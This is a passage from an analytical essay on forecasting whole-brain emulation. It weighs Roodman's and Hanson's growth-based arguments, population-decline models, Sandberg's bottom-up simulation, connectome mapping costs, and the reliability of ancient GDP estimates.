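This breaks one link of the loop, because extra output no longer produces extra people. People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, argues that slower population growth prevented the explosion.

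### Roodman's model and its random shocks

Roodman's paper is dated June 2020 and uses data through 2019, though he posted it to arXiv only in May 2026. He fits his model to world product instead of population because people can reinvest output in machines, schools and research as well as in children, so the loop might continue even if births fall.

Roodman has a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. The standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow steadily for reasons outside the model. Roodman instead makes every input depend on output. Steady growth then almost never occurs, and the economy tends either to explode or to run down. He simulates two economies whose technology, capital and skills start at nearly the same level, 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in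 the other. The first hardly changes for a long time and then explodes, while the second decays.

Roodman's example allows for the obvious objection that ideas are getting harder to find. It remains unstable unless a 1% improvement in technology cuts the progress that a given research budget buys by more than 9%, and his rough estimate from American data is 3%. The example also includes falling birth rates, but assumes that parents spend correspondingly more on education and that the two effects cancel out. He chose the size of those effects arbitrarily, so the example shows only that the loop could continue with smaller families.

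Most earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated the misses as errors around it. In Roodman's model, chance changes the course of history itself. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because growth depends on size. The equation becomes

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + random shocks

where δ is a slow loss of productive capacity, close to zero in his results. The shocks get larger as the economy grows, according to a formula that Roodman chose because it keeps the equation solvable. He concedes that this may misstate how much chance there was in economic history. With the equation he can rerun history thousands of times from the same start in 10,000 BCE. In some runs somebody might invent the wheel a thousand years early, and in others nobody ever would.

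Roodman's preferred fit uses figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with roughly one per decade after 1950 so that ordinary booms and slumps don't distort the long trend. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. The median explosion year is 2047, with a standard error of eight years that covers only part of the uncertainty. Most of the past figures fall near the middle of the range the model predicts for them. However, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient figures are good enough to support such a curve.

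Roodman also fitted the model to population. He got nearly the same B, 0.56, but a median explosion year of 2175. He thinks falling birth rates probably explain the delay. His B is about half of Kremer's main estimate.

### Why 2047 is earlier than actual growth implies

The time-left formula reveals a problem with the date. If B is 0.55 and the economy grows by 3% a year, the explosion is

1 / (0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 61 years

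away. Counting from 2019, that gives 2080. An explosion in 2047 would be only 28 years after 2019, which requires a much higher growth rate:

1 / (0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5%

Roodman's published coefficients give a growth rate for 2019 that is more than twice the actual one. Putting his estimate of world product for that year into g = s × y^B gives 7.1%, or about 6.4% after allowing for the effect of the random shocks. In his own data, world product grew by 2.9%.

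The gap arises because the model infers growth from the size of the economy alone. An economy as large as that of 2019 should grow by 6% or 7% a year on the trend since 10,000 BCE. The model treats the shortfall as chance, with no bearing on later growth, so it forecasts an immediate return to the trend. Growth would then have reached about 8.7% by 2026, whereas the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for that year.

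Roodman acknowledges the problem. He checked where each observation fell within its predicted range and found that the positions rose steadily from 1820 to 1913 and have fallen steadily since 1960. Independent shocks should rarely produce such runs. Sixty years of slipping further below the trend look more like a lasting change than bad luck, which makes 2080 easier to defend than 2047. But even 2080 requires growth to have started accelerating in 2019, and as long as growth stays near 3%, the predicted explosion will remain about 61 years away.

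### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that will eventually matter, and he suggests three candidates.

The equation assumes that new technology and investment take effect instantly everywhere, which may be close enough when growth is 1% a year but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. Correcting this would keep projected output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous. The model also more or less fixes how people divide output between consumption and investment, while real people would respond to such extreme change or even anticipate it.

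The last is nature, since the economy receives only limited energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman adds natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. In this simulation growth accelerates as before, but as the explosion approaches, the resources run out and output collapses to zero.

The two remaining possibilities, in his view, are that output grows hugely without becoming infinite, with artificial intelligence as the most plausible cause, or that the economy destroys something it depends on. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. The year 2047 is then a rough limit on how long the old trend can last, and the model doesn't predict which outcome will follow.

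### How emulation would restore the loop

If falling birth rates stopped population from growing with output, emulation could restore that relationship. Ems could multiply as fast as factories built computers to run them, and some would do research, so the number of minds producing ideas would again rise with output.

The growth curve gives no reason to expect emulation in particular, because ordinary AI would have the same effect and the equation doesn't depend on how the minds are made. Alexander suggests that AI could restart explosive growth by letting money buy more researchers. Roodman imagines machines that bear little resemblance to the brain.

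The repair argument also weakens the case for using the curve to date emulation. If the explosion can't happen until emulation restores the loop, its date depends on when emulation arrives, which a forecaster has to estimate some other way. The curve could supply that date only if a substitute for extra people tends to appear once the economy reaches the right size. Roodman defends the old trend more generally, arguing that a complete break with the past is an extra assumption that a simpler account of history doesn't need. But his own figures since 1960 are evidence of such a break.

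Restoring the loop wouldn't cause an explosion immediately, either. If emulation arrived in 2060, with the economy growing by 3% a year, and only restored the old feedback with a B of 0.55, the explosion would come in about 2121. It would come earlier only if emulations multiplied much faster than people ever did, as Hanson expects.

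## The view that growth will slow, which sets a deadline and not a date

Falling birth rates have already weakened the link between output and population. If women go on having fewer than about 2.1 children each, the world's population will shrink, and so will the number of potential inventors. Hanson had expected an era of faster growth within about a century, but he later came to think this decline was likelier. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation to start in about 40 years and last for several centuries. If he is right, engineers have limited time to make progress on emulation before the pause, but his forecast doesn't give a date for emulation itself.

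### Why a shrinking population approaches a ceiling

The economist Charles Jones worked out what standard theories of growth imply when population falls. The simplest model in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts much as Kremer's does, with knowledge growing at a rate proportional to the number of people. A constant population then produces constant growth. If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year, the growth rate of knowledge also falls by 1% a year, and all the future gains add up to a finite total. Income per person approaches a ceiling:

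final income = current income × e^(g/η)

Here g is the initial growth rate of income per person and η is the rate at which population falls. If both are 1%, the ceiling is e (about 2.7) times current income.

The ceiling is lower if new ideas get harder to find. Jones uses estimates of how fast that happens to put the ceiling at 60 to 90% above current income. Steady growth of 1% a year would reach that level in 46 to 65 years. His formulas imply that half of the remaining gain in knowledge comes within 49 to 73 years. He reports longer times, 85 to 133 years, but those match a population shrinking by half a percent a year.

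In these models, a constant population, unlike a shrinking one, can raise living standards without limit. Even a small one keeps adding ideas, though living standards may rise ever more slowly. Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have, and finds that society can wait too long to encourage births. In his example, once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the same ceiling on living standards, because the ideas that extra children would produce add too little to what people already know.

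Jones says his results are not a forecast. He mentions that medicine might end most deaths, high-fertility groups might come to dominate the population, or AI might produce the ideas.

### How much innovation is left

Hanson quantified the same worry in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He equates "73.3 years from now" with about 2097, so he must have written the post around late 2023.

He assumes that the world finds innovations at a rate proportional to the size of its economy. The economy grows with a doubling time D until it peaks, then shrinks forever with a halving time H. Hanson asks how long it would have had to keep growing after the peak to produce as much in total as the shrinking economy ever will. Call that time T, and set yearly output at the peak to 1. Over T years, the growing economy produces

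(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

The shrinking economy produces less each year, and its output over all future time adds up to

H / ln 2

Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the world economy's average doubling time since 1980. He assumes that the decline starts in 30 years and that output falls as fast as population. If population halves every 60 years, T is 23.9 × log2(1 + 60/23.9), or 43.3 years. Adding the 30 years of growth before the peak gives 73.3 years.

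| Halving time | Births per woman | Years' worth of innovation after the peak | Total, including 30 years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28 | 58 |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 43 | 73 |
| 120 years | 1.77 | 62 | 92 |

Hanson gives 1.68 births for the last row, but that is inconsistent with the other two rows, which use 2.1 births as the replacement level. At 1.68, population would halve every 93 years and the total would be 85.

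The total doesn't depend much on how fast the decline is. Quadrupling the halving time adds only 34 years' worth of innovation. The result is also close to Jones's. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, Hanson's formula gives 47 years' worth after the peak, near the bottom of the range of 46 to 65 that follows from Jones's model, in which ideas get harder to find.

Hanson's simplification probably makes the totals too high, because a real economy would slow before it peaked and so would produce less than one that grew at full speed until its peak.

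### Why count progress in doublings

These are years of progress at the old pace, not calendar years. With a halving time of 60 years, the world makes about 28 of its remaining 43 years of progress in the first 60 years of decline, about 8 more in the next 60, and ever less after that. Progress therefore continues after 2097, but by then the world has made much less than it would have with steady growth, and it never quite catches up.

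If economic growth slows, a forecast that assumes the present pace will give the wrong date for emulation, but the number of economic doublings it implies can still be right. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, from August 2023, Hanson assumes that total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity, which doubles whenever a steadily growing economy does. Under that assumption, someone who thinks emulation is 60 years away at the present pace is saying that it needs about 2.5 more doublings. Hanson's middle case leaves room for the equivalent of 3.1 doublings.

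This conflicts with his older forecast, which dated the next era to about 2075 and required six more doublings after 2008. If output doubles every 23.9 years and peaks in about 2053, it doubles less than twice between 2008 and the peak. Even counting all the innovation during the decline, the total is equivalent to fewer than four doublings, so the next era wouldn't begin before the pause.

The unit is less reliable for a single technology than for the whole economy. So few people work directly on brain emulation that a shrinking world could still put ten times as many on it, and scanning and cell models might then advance faster than before. It would be harder to make computers cheaper this way, because chip factories cost so much to build that they need a very large market. Hanson expects a shrinking economy to move away from methods with high fixed costs.

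### When population might peak

Official projections put the start of the decline much later than Hanson does. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN estimates an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

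The UN's date for the peak allows 60 years of growth before it instead of 30, which raises the totals in Hanson's three cases to 88, 103 and 122 years' worth of innovation. Hanson had written that a later peak couldn't change the answer much, and that the world should expect no more than a century's worth of further innovation. Two of his three cases now exceed that limit.

But the UN has been revising its figures downwards. According to Our World in Data (2024), the 2022 edition had put the peak at about 10.4 billion in 2086. The United Nations (2024) now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did ten years earlier. Its projections for single countries can also be far off. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that UN demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the actual number was 230,000.

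The 2024 edition puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman. In the abstract of *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), posted on Marginal Revolution, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. They fitted a model to 236 countries and found a downward country-specific trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. Population would still grow for some time, because so many women are now young enough to have children.

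An earlier peak is therefore easy to imagine. In the UN's low-fertility case, population starts to fall around the early 2060s (Buchholz 2026, *Global population growth is slowing*). Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) includes a scenario in which population peaks at 8.9 billion by 2053, almost exactly Hanson's date. His 30-year estimate now looks like a plausible pessimistic case rather than the central one.

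### A forecast with two humps

The effect on an emulation forecast depends on how much progress emulation still needs. The table uses Hanson's middle case, in which the economy peaks after 30 years and then halves every 60 years.

| Progress needed, in years at the old pace | Calendar years until the world has made it |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 42 |
| 50 | 63 |
| 60 | 100 |
| 70 | 208 |
| 75 | not before the economy recovers |

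A technology that needs 50 years' worth of progress arrives 13 years late. One that needs 70 years' worth arrives more than a century late, and one that needs 75 cannot arrive until the decline ends.

In Sandberg's forecast, the delay affects later dates much more than earlier ones. If all the progress in his model keeps pace with the world economy, the quarter of his dates that came before 2053 don't move, and his median moves only from 2064 to about 2067. But a quarter of his successful runs ended after 2080, and that cutoff moves to about 2106. Any run that would have ended after 2097 now ends after the pause.

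How long that takes depends on who has children in the meantime. Hanson expects population to recover through insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and some Orthodox Jews. Readers of Overcoming Bias put the Amish at 378,190 people in 2023, with a doubling time of about twenty years. At that rate, the Amish alone would reach 8.2 billion around 2311. Other groups would make the recovery come sooner, though one reader points out that Amish growth has slowed since 2012. Innovation might take longer to recover than population, because Hanson expects these groups to discard many modern values and inventions. He also argues that innovation can't return to its old pace until the economy regains its old size.

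The forecast therefore has two humps, one in this century and the early part of the next, and another in the 2300s or later, with little probability between them. A single median describes it badly. A forecaster who gives emulation a 55% chance of arriving before the pause has a median in the first hump. If a disappointing result lowers that chance to 45%, the median jumps by two centuries or more, although the forecaster's opinion has barely changed. It is more informative to give the chance of meeting the deadline and a separate range of dates for each hump.

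### Could fewer people innovate as much?

Several of Hanson's readers think he exaggerates the importance of population size. One commenter believes that with much better institutions, a population a tenth as large could innovate more than today's. Hanson had already noted in his post that firms and governments have long tried to promote local innovation, with little success. That is a reason to doubt easy gains, but it doesn't rule out someone finding a better way in the next hundred years.

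Another commenter points out that Europe lost half its people to the Black Death and then had the Renaissance. Others note that the world innovated a great deal in the past two centuries with far fewer people. Jones accepts that a small population can innovate, as these examples show, but they are weaker evidence about a population that keeps shrinking for centuries after others have found the easier ideas. Another objection is that innovation would slow but never stop, so people would keep getting richer. That is also true in Jones's models, but incomes there rise towards a ceiling, and emulation may need more knowledge than that ceiling allows.

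The world could also make better use of the people it has. In a passage quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. Hanson, however, thinks innovation is probably lower in Africa, the last region with high fertility, and that an ageing world will have fewer of the young people who innovate most.

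Hanson's formula gives a rough estimate of how much progress such a reserve of talent could add. If the world doubled its innovation per unit of output at the peak and kept it there, that would have the same effect as doubling H. In the middle case, this adds about 19 years' worth of progress, for a total of 92. That could be enough for emulation to arrive before the pause, but the gain happens only once, while the decline continues.

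AI that does research could remove the deadline, since the number of researchers would no longer depend on births. Hanson accepts this, but in 2023 he thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI in time. Progress since then makes that judgement look much too cautious. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones gives a better reason for doubt, that growth may depend on whichever essential tasks remain hard to automate. If some of those tasks still need people, a shrinking population would continue to hold research back.

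## The view that the date must be built up from neuroscience, computing and cost

A bottom-up forecast estimates when each technology that emulation needs will be ready, without using world product. Emulation can't arrive until all of them are ready, so the forecast date is when the last one is ready. That date tends to be later than the separate estimates suggest. If scanning, cell models and computers each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 12.5%.

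### The roadmap of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report supplied the computing part of such a list. They distinguished eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum states, and estimated how much work a computer would have to do at most of them. At the level of electrophysiology, for example, a model follows the voltages and currents in each part of each cell. They divided the brain's cells into 10^15 such parts, allowed about 1,000 arithmetic operations per part at each step, and assumed 10,000 steps a second:

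10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 operations a second

They dated each level by extending two price trends. The computing power that a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The table gives the year in which, on each trend, $1 million would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | What the model follows | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
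|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

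A project with $1 billion could start 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if an electrophysiological model is detailed enough. On the slower trend, only a project with about $1 billion would have enough computing power by then, in 2049.

The faster trend already looks too optimistic. On that trend, $1 million should have bought 10^19 operations a second by about 2023. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay, Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons needs about that much computing power, or about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs). A $1 million budget would allow $50 for each GPU, far less than they actually cost.

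### From random draws to a distribution

Sandberg replaced the fixed levels and trends with random ones in his 2014 model. Each run draws six quantities:

- **The level of detail.** The draws centre on electrophysiology, with a variance of one level.
- **The computing budget.** It lies between $1 million and $1 billion, and a budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
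- **The computing trend.** Sandberg resampled the historical price data at random and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample, so that progress eventually levels off.
- **The start of research on scanning whole brains.** It comes at some point within 30 years.
- **The time scanning takes.** The average is about ten years from that start, with a standard deviation of ten.
- **The time the neuroscience takes.** This means learning to turn a scan into a working model. It runs from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

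Suppose a run draws electrophysiology, a budget of $30 million and a computing curve that makes the necessary power affordable in 2058. Research starts in 2027, scanning succeeds in 2039 and the neuroscience succeeds in 2051. The first emulation in this run therefore comes in 2058, and computing is the cause of the delay. The median date across all successful runs is 2064, and only 2.4% of the dates fall before 2040.

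Computing came last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg points out that the last requirement determines how much warning the world would get. If computing comes last, researchers will probably emulate smaller animals while they wait for computers powerful enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough might follow decades of apparent failure. By then computers might be so cheap that $1 million could pay for hundreds of emulations or, in some runs, billions.

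The order of the bottlenecks depends on the price data. With an older price series, neuroscience came last in 51% of runs and computing in 32%.

The shape of the curve matters even more. An S-shaped curve implies a minimum price for computing, an assumption Sandberg calls pessimistic and not obviously true. When he fitted plain exponential curves, which never level off, and changed nothing else in the model, the median moved to 2115. The middle half of the dates ran from 2101 to 2129, which doesn't overlap with the original 2053 to 2080. The exponential gives later dates because it follows the long-run average and misses a speed-up in the data after 2000.

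By 2100 the S-shaped curves have spread so far apart that the 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 powers of ten. At the top of that range, a dollar buys about 3 × 10^52 instructions a second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of matter, all computing at that limit.

Another of Sandberg's figures is hard to reconcile with the roadmap. He finds emulation unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the proteome level. The roadmap puts that level at 10^26 operations a second, or about 10^20 MIPS. The higher figure may be only a slip in the text, but if the model uses it, many of the runs predict sufficient computing power too late.

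### What neuroscientists have mapped and recorded

Sandberg's scanning and neuroscience inputs were guesses, and results from animals are beginning to show how accurate they were. The table summarises the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, and activity recordings show when they fire.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded individually |
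|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, partly corrected | Up to 1 million at once |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 cells corrected at release | About 100 at once from one probe |

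Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The recordings are also short and slow. In one large worm study, researchers filmed about 150 neurons in each worm's head for 16 minutes, taking 1.7 images a second. The method used to record a million mouse neurons takes two images a second, while some neurons fire 50 times a second or more.

The most valuable data combine wiring and activity from the same animal. Teams at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva as it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the teams expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

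Working models cover only a small part of what these animals do. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used the fly's wiring map to model its whole brain. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing taste neurons, activity spread much as it does in real flies and activated the neurons for feeding. But most of the model brain was silent, and it couldn't fly, court or learn. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce a worm's basic crawling. Its members still hope to add learning and the ability to follow a scent.

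### Why data holds emulation back more than hardware

Slow computers can't be the reason there is still no convincing emulation of the worm, forty years after researchers published its wiring map in 1986. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

Even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, such as how strongly it responds to each input and how fast it recovers after firing. A model of the worm therefore has between 30,000 and 3 million. Researchers need recordings of the real neurons to set these numbers, but the worm is unusually hard to record because it bends its whole body as it crawls and its head moves nearly twice its own width every second. Other animals are hard to record in different ways because of their size, so a method that works on one animal often fails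 on the next.

More recordings of the same kind might not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different settings can produce the same activity, so a model with the wrong settings can still match a recording. They want experimenters to switch individual neurons on and off and watch how the rest respond, which rules out more of the wrong settings.

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, at between 1/65 and 1/119 of real-time speed. The network wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers had to guess its wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron several times fewer connections than a real one has. The GPUs also spent much of their time waiting for data from one another, so memory and communication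 are now the main hardware problems.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the 2025 findings, accordingly names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. This is compatible with Sandberg's model, in which computing was the most common cause of delay. Sandberg was asking which requirement would be met last, perhaps fifty years on, while the summary describes what holds researchers back today. The hardware estimates of 2025 and 2026 also assume fairly simple neurons. If an emulation must simulate the chemistry inside each cell, it would need 10^25 operations a second by the roadmap's estimate, a million times what Schons allows for, and computing could again be the last requirement met.

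### What a wiring map costs

To map a brain's wiring, researchers slice the preserved brain into sheets a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each sheet and use software to trace every neuron from one image to the next. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two, so people have to check the tracing. This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

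The first worm map cost about $16,000 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* includes a projection that reaches about $1 around 2030. The summary also sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the price that each budget allows:

mouse: $1 billion / 70 million ≈ $14 per neuron

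human: $100 billion / 86 billion ≈ $1.16 per neuron

If the projection is right, a human map will come within its budget in the early 2030s, but the past trend doesn't support that date. Between 1986 and 2025 the price per neuron fell 160-fold, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would take another 35 years to fall from $100 to $1. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. The $100 figure is also for small animals, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron.

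The case for a much faster fall in cost depends on automated proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete map of a mouse brain. Schons gives its figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. At least 95% of the money would have paid people to correct the software's errors.

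In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of corrected examples and rejects implausible joins. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce the proofreading cost in the Wellcome estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, and the cost of the whole map to between about $300 million and $560 million. Schons expects a first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, although at the start of his essay he gives $100 million and about five years.

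Two other methods might lower the cost further. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue up to about twenty times, so ordinary light microscopes can show connections that once required electron microscopes. The nonprofit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, which software can use as a label to trace the neuron. In a test on mouse tissue, these labels made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one 50,000th of a mouse brain, so nobody yet knows how well the method works at full scale.

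A human brain is more than 2,000 times the size of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Scaling up from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Worldwide spending on basic neuroscience is roughly $0.5 billion a year, according to the summary, so the first map would cost about as much as 200 years of that spending.

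Sandberg's model limits the budget for computing but not for scanning, and assumes that scanning a brain will take about as long as the Human Genome Project did. That helps explain why scanning came last in only 8% of his runs. Limiting the scanning budget too would make some of his dates later, by an amount that depends on how fast prices fall and how fast research budgets grow with the economy.

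### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring map wouldn't be enough to emulate a brain. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry. They don't show which receptors sit at a connection or which ion channels a cell has, and both affect how strongly the cell responds. They also tend to miss gap junctions, where electric current passes directly from one cell to another.

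Some signals don't follow the wiring. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that have no connection with the sender and change how they behave for seconds or hours. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. One team stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, because of neuropeptides, the signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict. Since wiring can't fully predict signals among the worm's 300 neurons, it is unlikely to do so among the 86 billion in a human brain.

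A map is also a snapshot of a dead brain, while a living brain keeps changing its connections as it learns. To emulate learning, a model needs the rules for those changes, but not every definition of emulation requires them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, defines a minimal brain emulation by its near-complete set of neurons, accurate wiring, variety of cell types and realistic timing. A model could meet that definition and never form a new memory. It would be a scientific success but would be poorly suited to work, and the growth argument depends on emulations that can do jobs.

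Expansion microscopy can fill some of the gaps, because dyes can mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue. Researchers have distinguished more than 20 proteins in one sample this way, but Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds.

### The dates that forecasters give now

Schons gives the most explicit recent dates. He expects a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years if somebody invests about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could also take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

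Sandberg's median of 2064 falls inside that range. Schons's optimistic date is earlier than at least three-quarters of the dates in Sandberg's successful runs, roughly as one would expect. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts aren't independent. Sandberg was among the experts who advised on the 2025 survey, and Schons's dates also rest on conversations with experts and on guesses from trends.

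Schons's budget for a human emulation depends on prices continuing to fall. He expects the whole emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, but estimates that the first wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He doubts that AI will speed up the whole schedule as much as it has sped up software, because chemistry limits the speed of much of the laboratory work.

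His date is also for a different achievement from the one Hanson and Sandberg forecast. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would be generic brains without any one person's memories or skills. Copying a particular person would come later, and he doesn't say when. A generic brain might still transform the economy, but only if it could learn a job as a child or an apprentice does. That requires the rules of learning, which a wiring map leaves out.

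### Unknown detail and long extrapolations

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, and this affects the date more than any measurement of current progress. In the roadmap, emulating the chemistry inside cells instead of spiking networks adds 25 years on the faster computing trend and 45 on the slower one. It also changes what a scan must capture. Sandberg's random draws spread this uncertainty over several levels of detail but can't reduce it, because the draws reflect the opinions of attendees at a 2007 workshop.

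Experiments on small animals could reduce the uncertainty about how much biological detail an emulation needs. If researchers had complete wiring, chemical and activity data from the same fly or fish, they could leave out one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stopped behaving like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this as the next step. Until someone runs these experiments, a forecaster has to guess whether emulating a human brain requires a larger version of today's methods or new ones.

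Trends are a poor guide this far ahead, as estimates for recording brain activity show. Filming a million mouse neurons twice a second yields 2 million readings a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would yield 14 billion, or 7,000 times as many. According to the summary, the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which puts a complete mouse recording about 55 years away. Zanichelli and colleagues count a hundredfold improvement since 2008, which would put it 33 years away. For a human brain, the same two trends give about 99 years and 59 years.

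Physics may prevent either trend from continuing that far. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't distinguish single cells much deeper than about 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible.

They and Schons therefore expect researchers to infer how neurons behave from their shape, wiring and chemistry, using rules learned from small animals whose neural activity they can record in full. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Every bottom-up forecast of a date for human emulation depends on this approach or a substitute, and the approach has no track record to extrapolate from.

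## Whether the historical record can support a date

The growth-based argument relies on the economic record for two claims, that world growth has jumped before and that the timing of those jumps gives some information about the next one. Most of that record covers times when nobody measured output and few governments counted their people. The claim about timing is far more sensitive to errors in the record than the claim about jumps, which can hold despite large errors because output now doubles within decades but took centuries or more to double for most of history.

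### How economists estimate ancient output

World product equals population times income per person. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, took his populations from Kremer and his incomes since 1820 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. He noticed that from 1820 until about the Second World War, the world's population grew faster the richer people were. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. For dates before 1820, he used this relation to infer income from population growth.

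De Long reasons that population grows when people produce more than they need to subsist, so a fast-growing population must have had income to spare. Kremer builds a similar Malthusian assumption into his model, so the series is partly built on the theory that researchers use it to test. When population growth speeds up, De Long's method also raises income, so world product speeds up more than population does. When he reprinted the paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), De Long called his income estimates "largely-Malthusian" and said the work needed updating.

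Errors in the population figures matter more than errors in the inferred incomes. In De Long's estimates, world product rises 158-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. Population grows 106-fold, while income per person grows only 1.5-fold.

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six sets of population estimates and found that all rest on educated guesses. Many later series borrow from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their figures for before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. Ben Garfinkel, who opened the discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Another researcher gave most of the economist Colin Clark's estimates a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate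 and calculated the population from it. Fitting a growth curve to such estimates partly recovers the rate Clark assumed.

The estimates agree fairly well, but largely because their authors copied from one another. De Long warns that their closeness doesn't make them correct.

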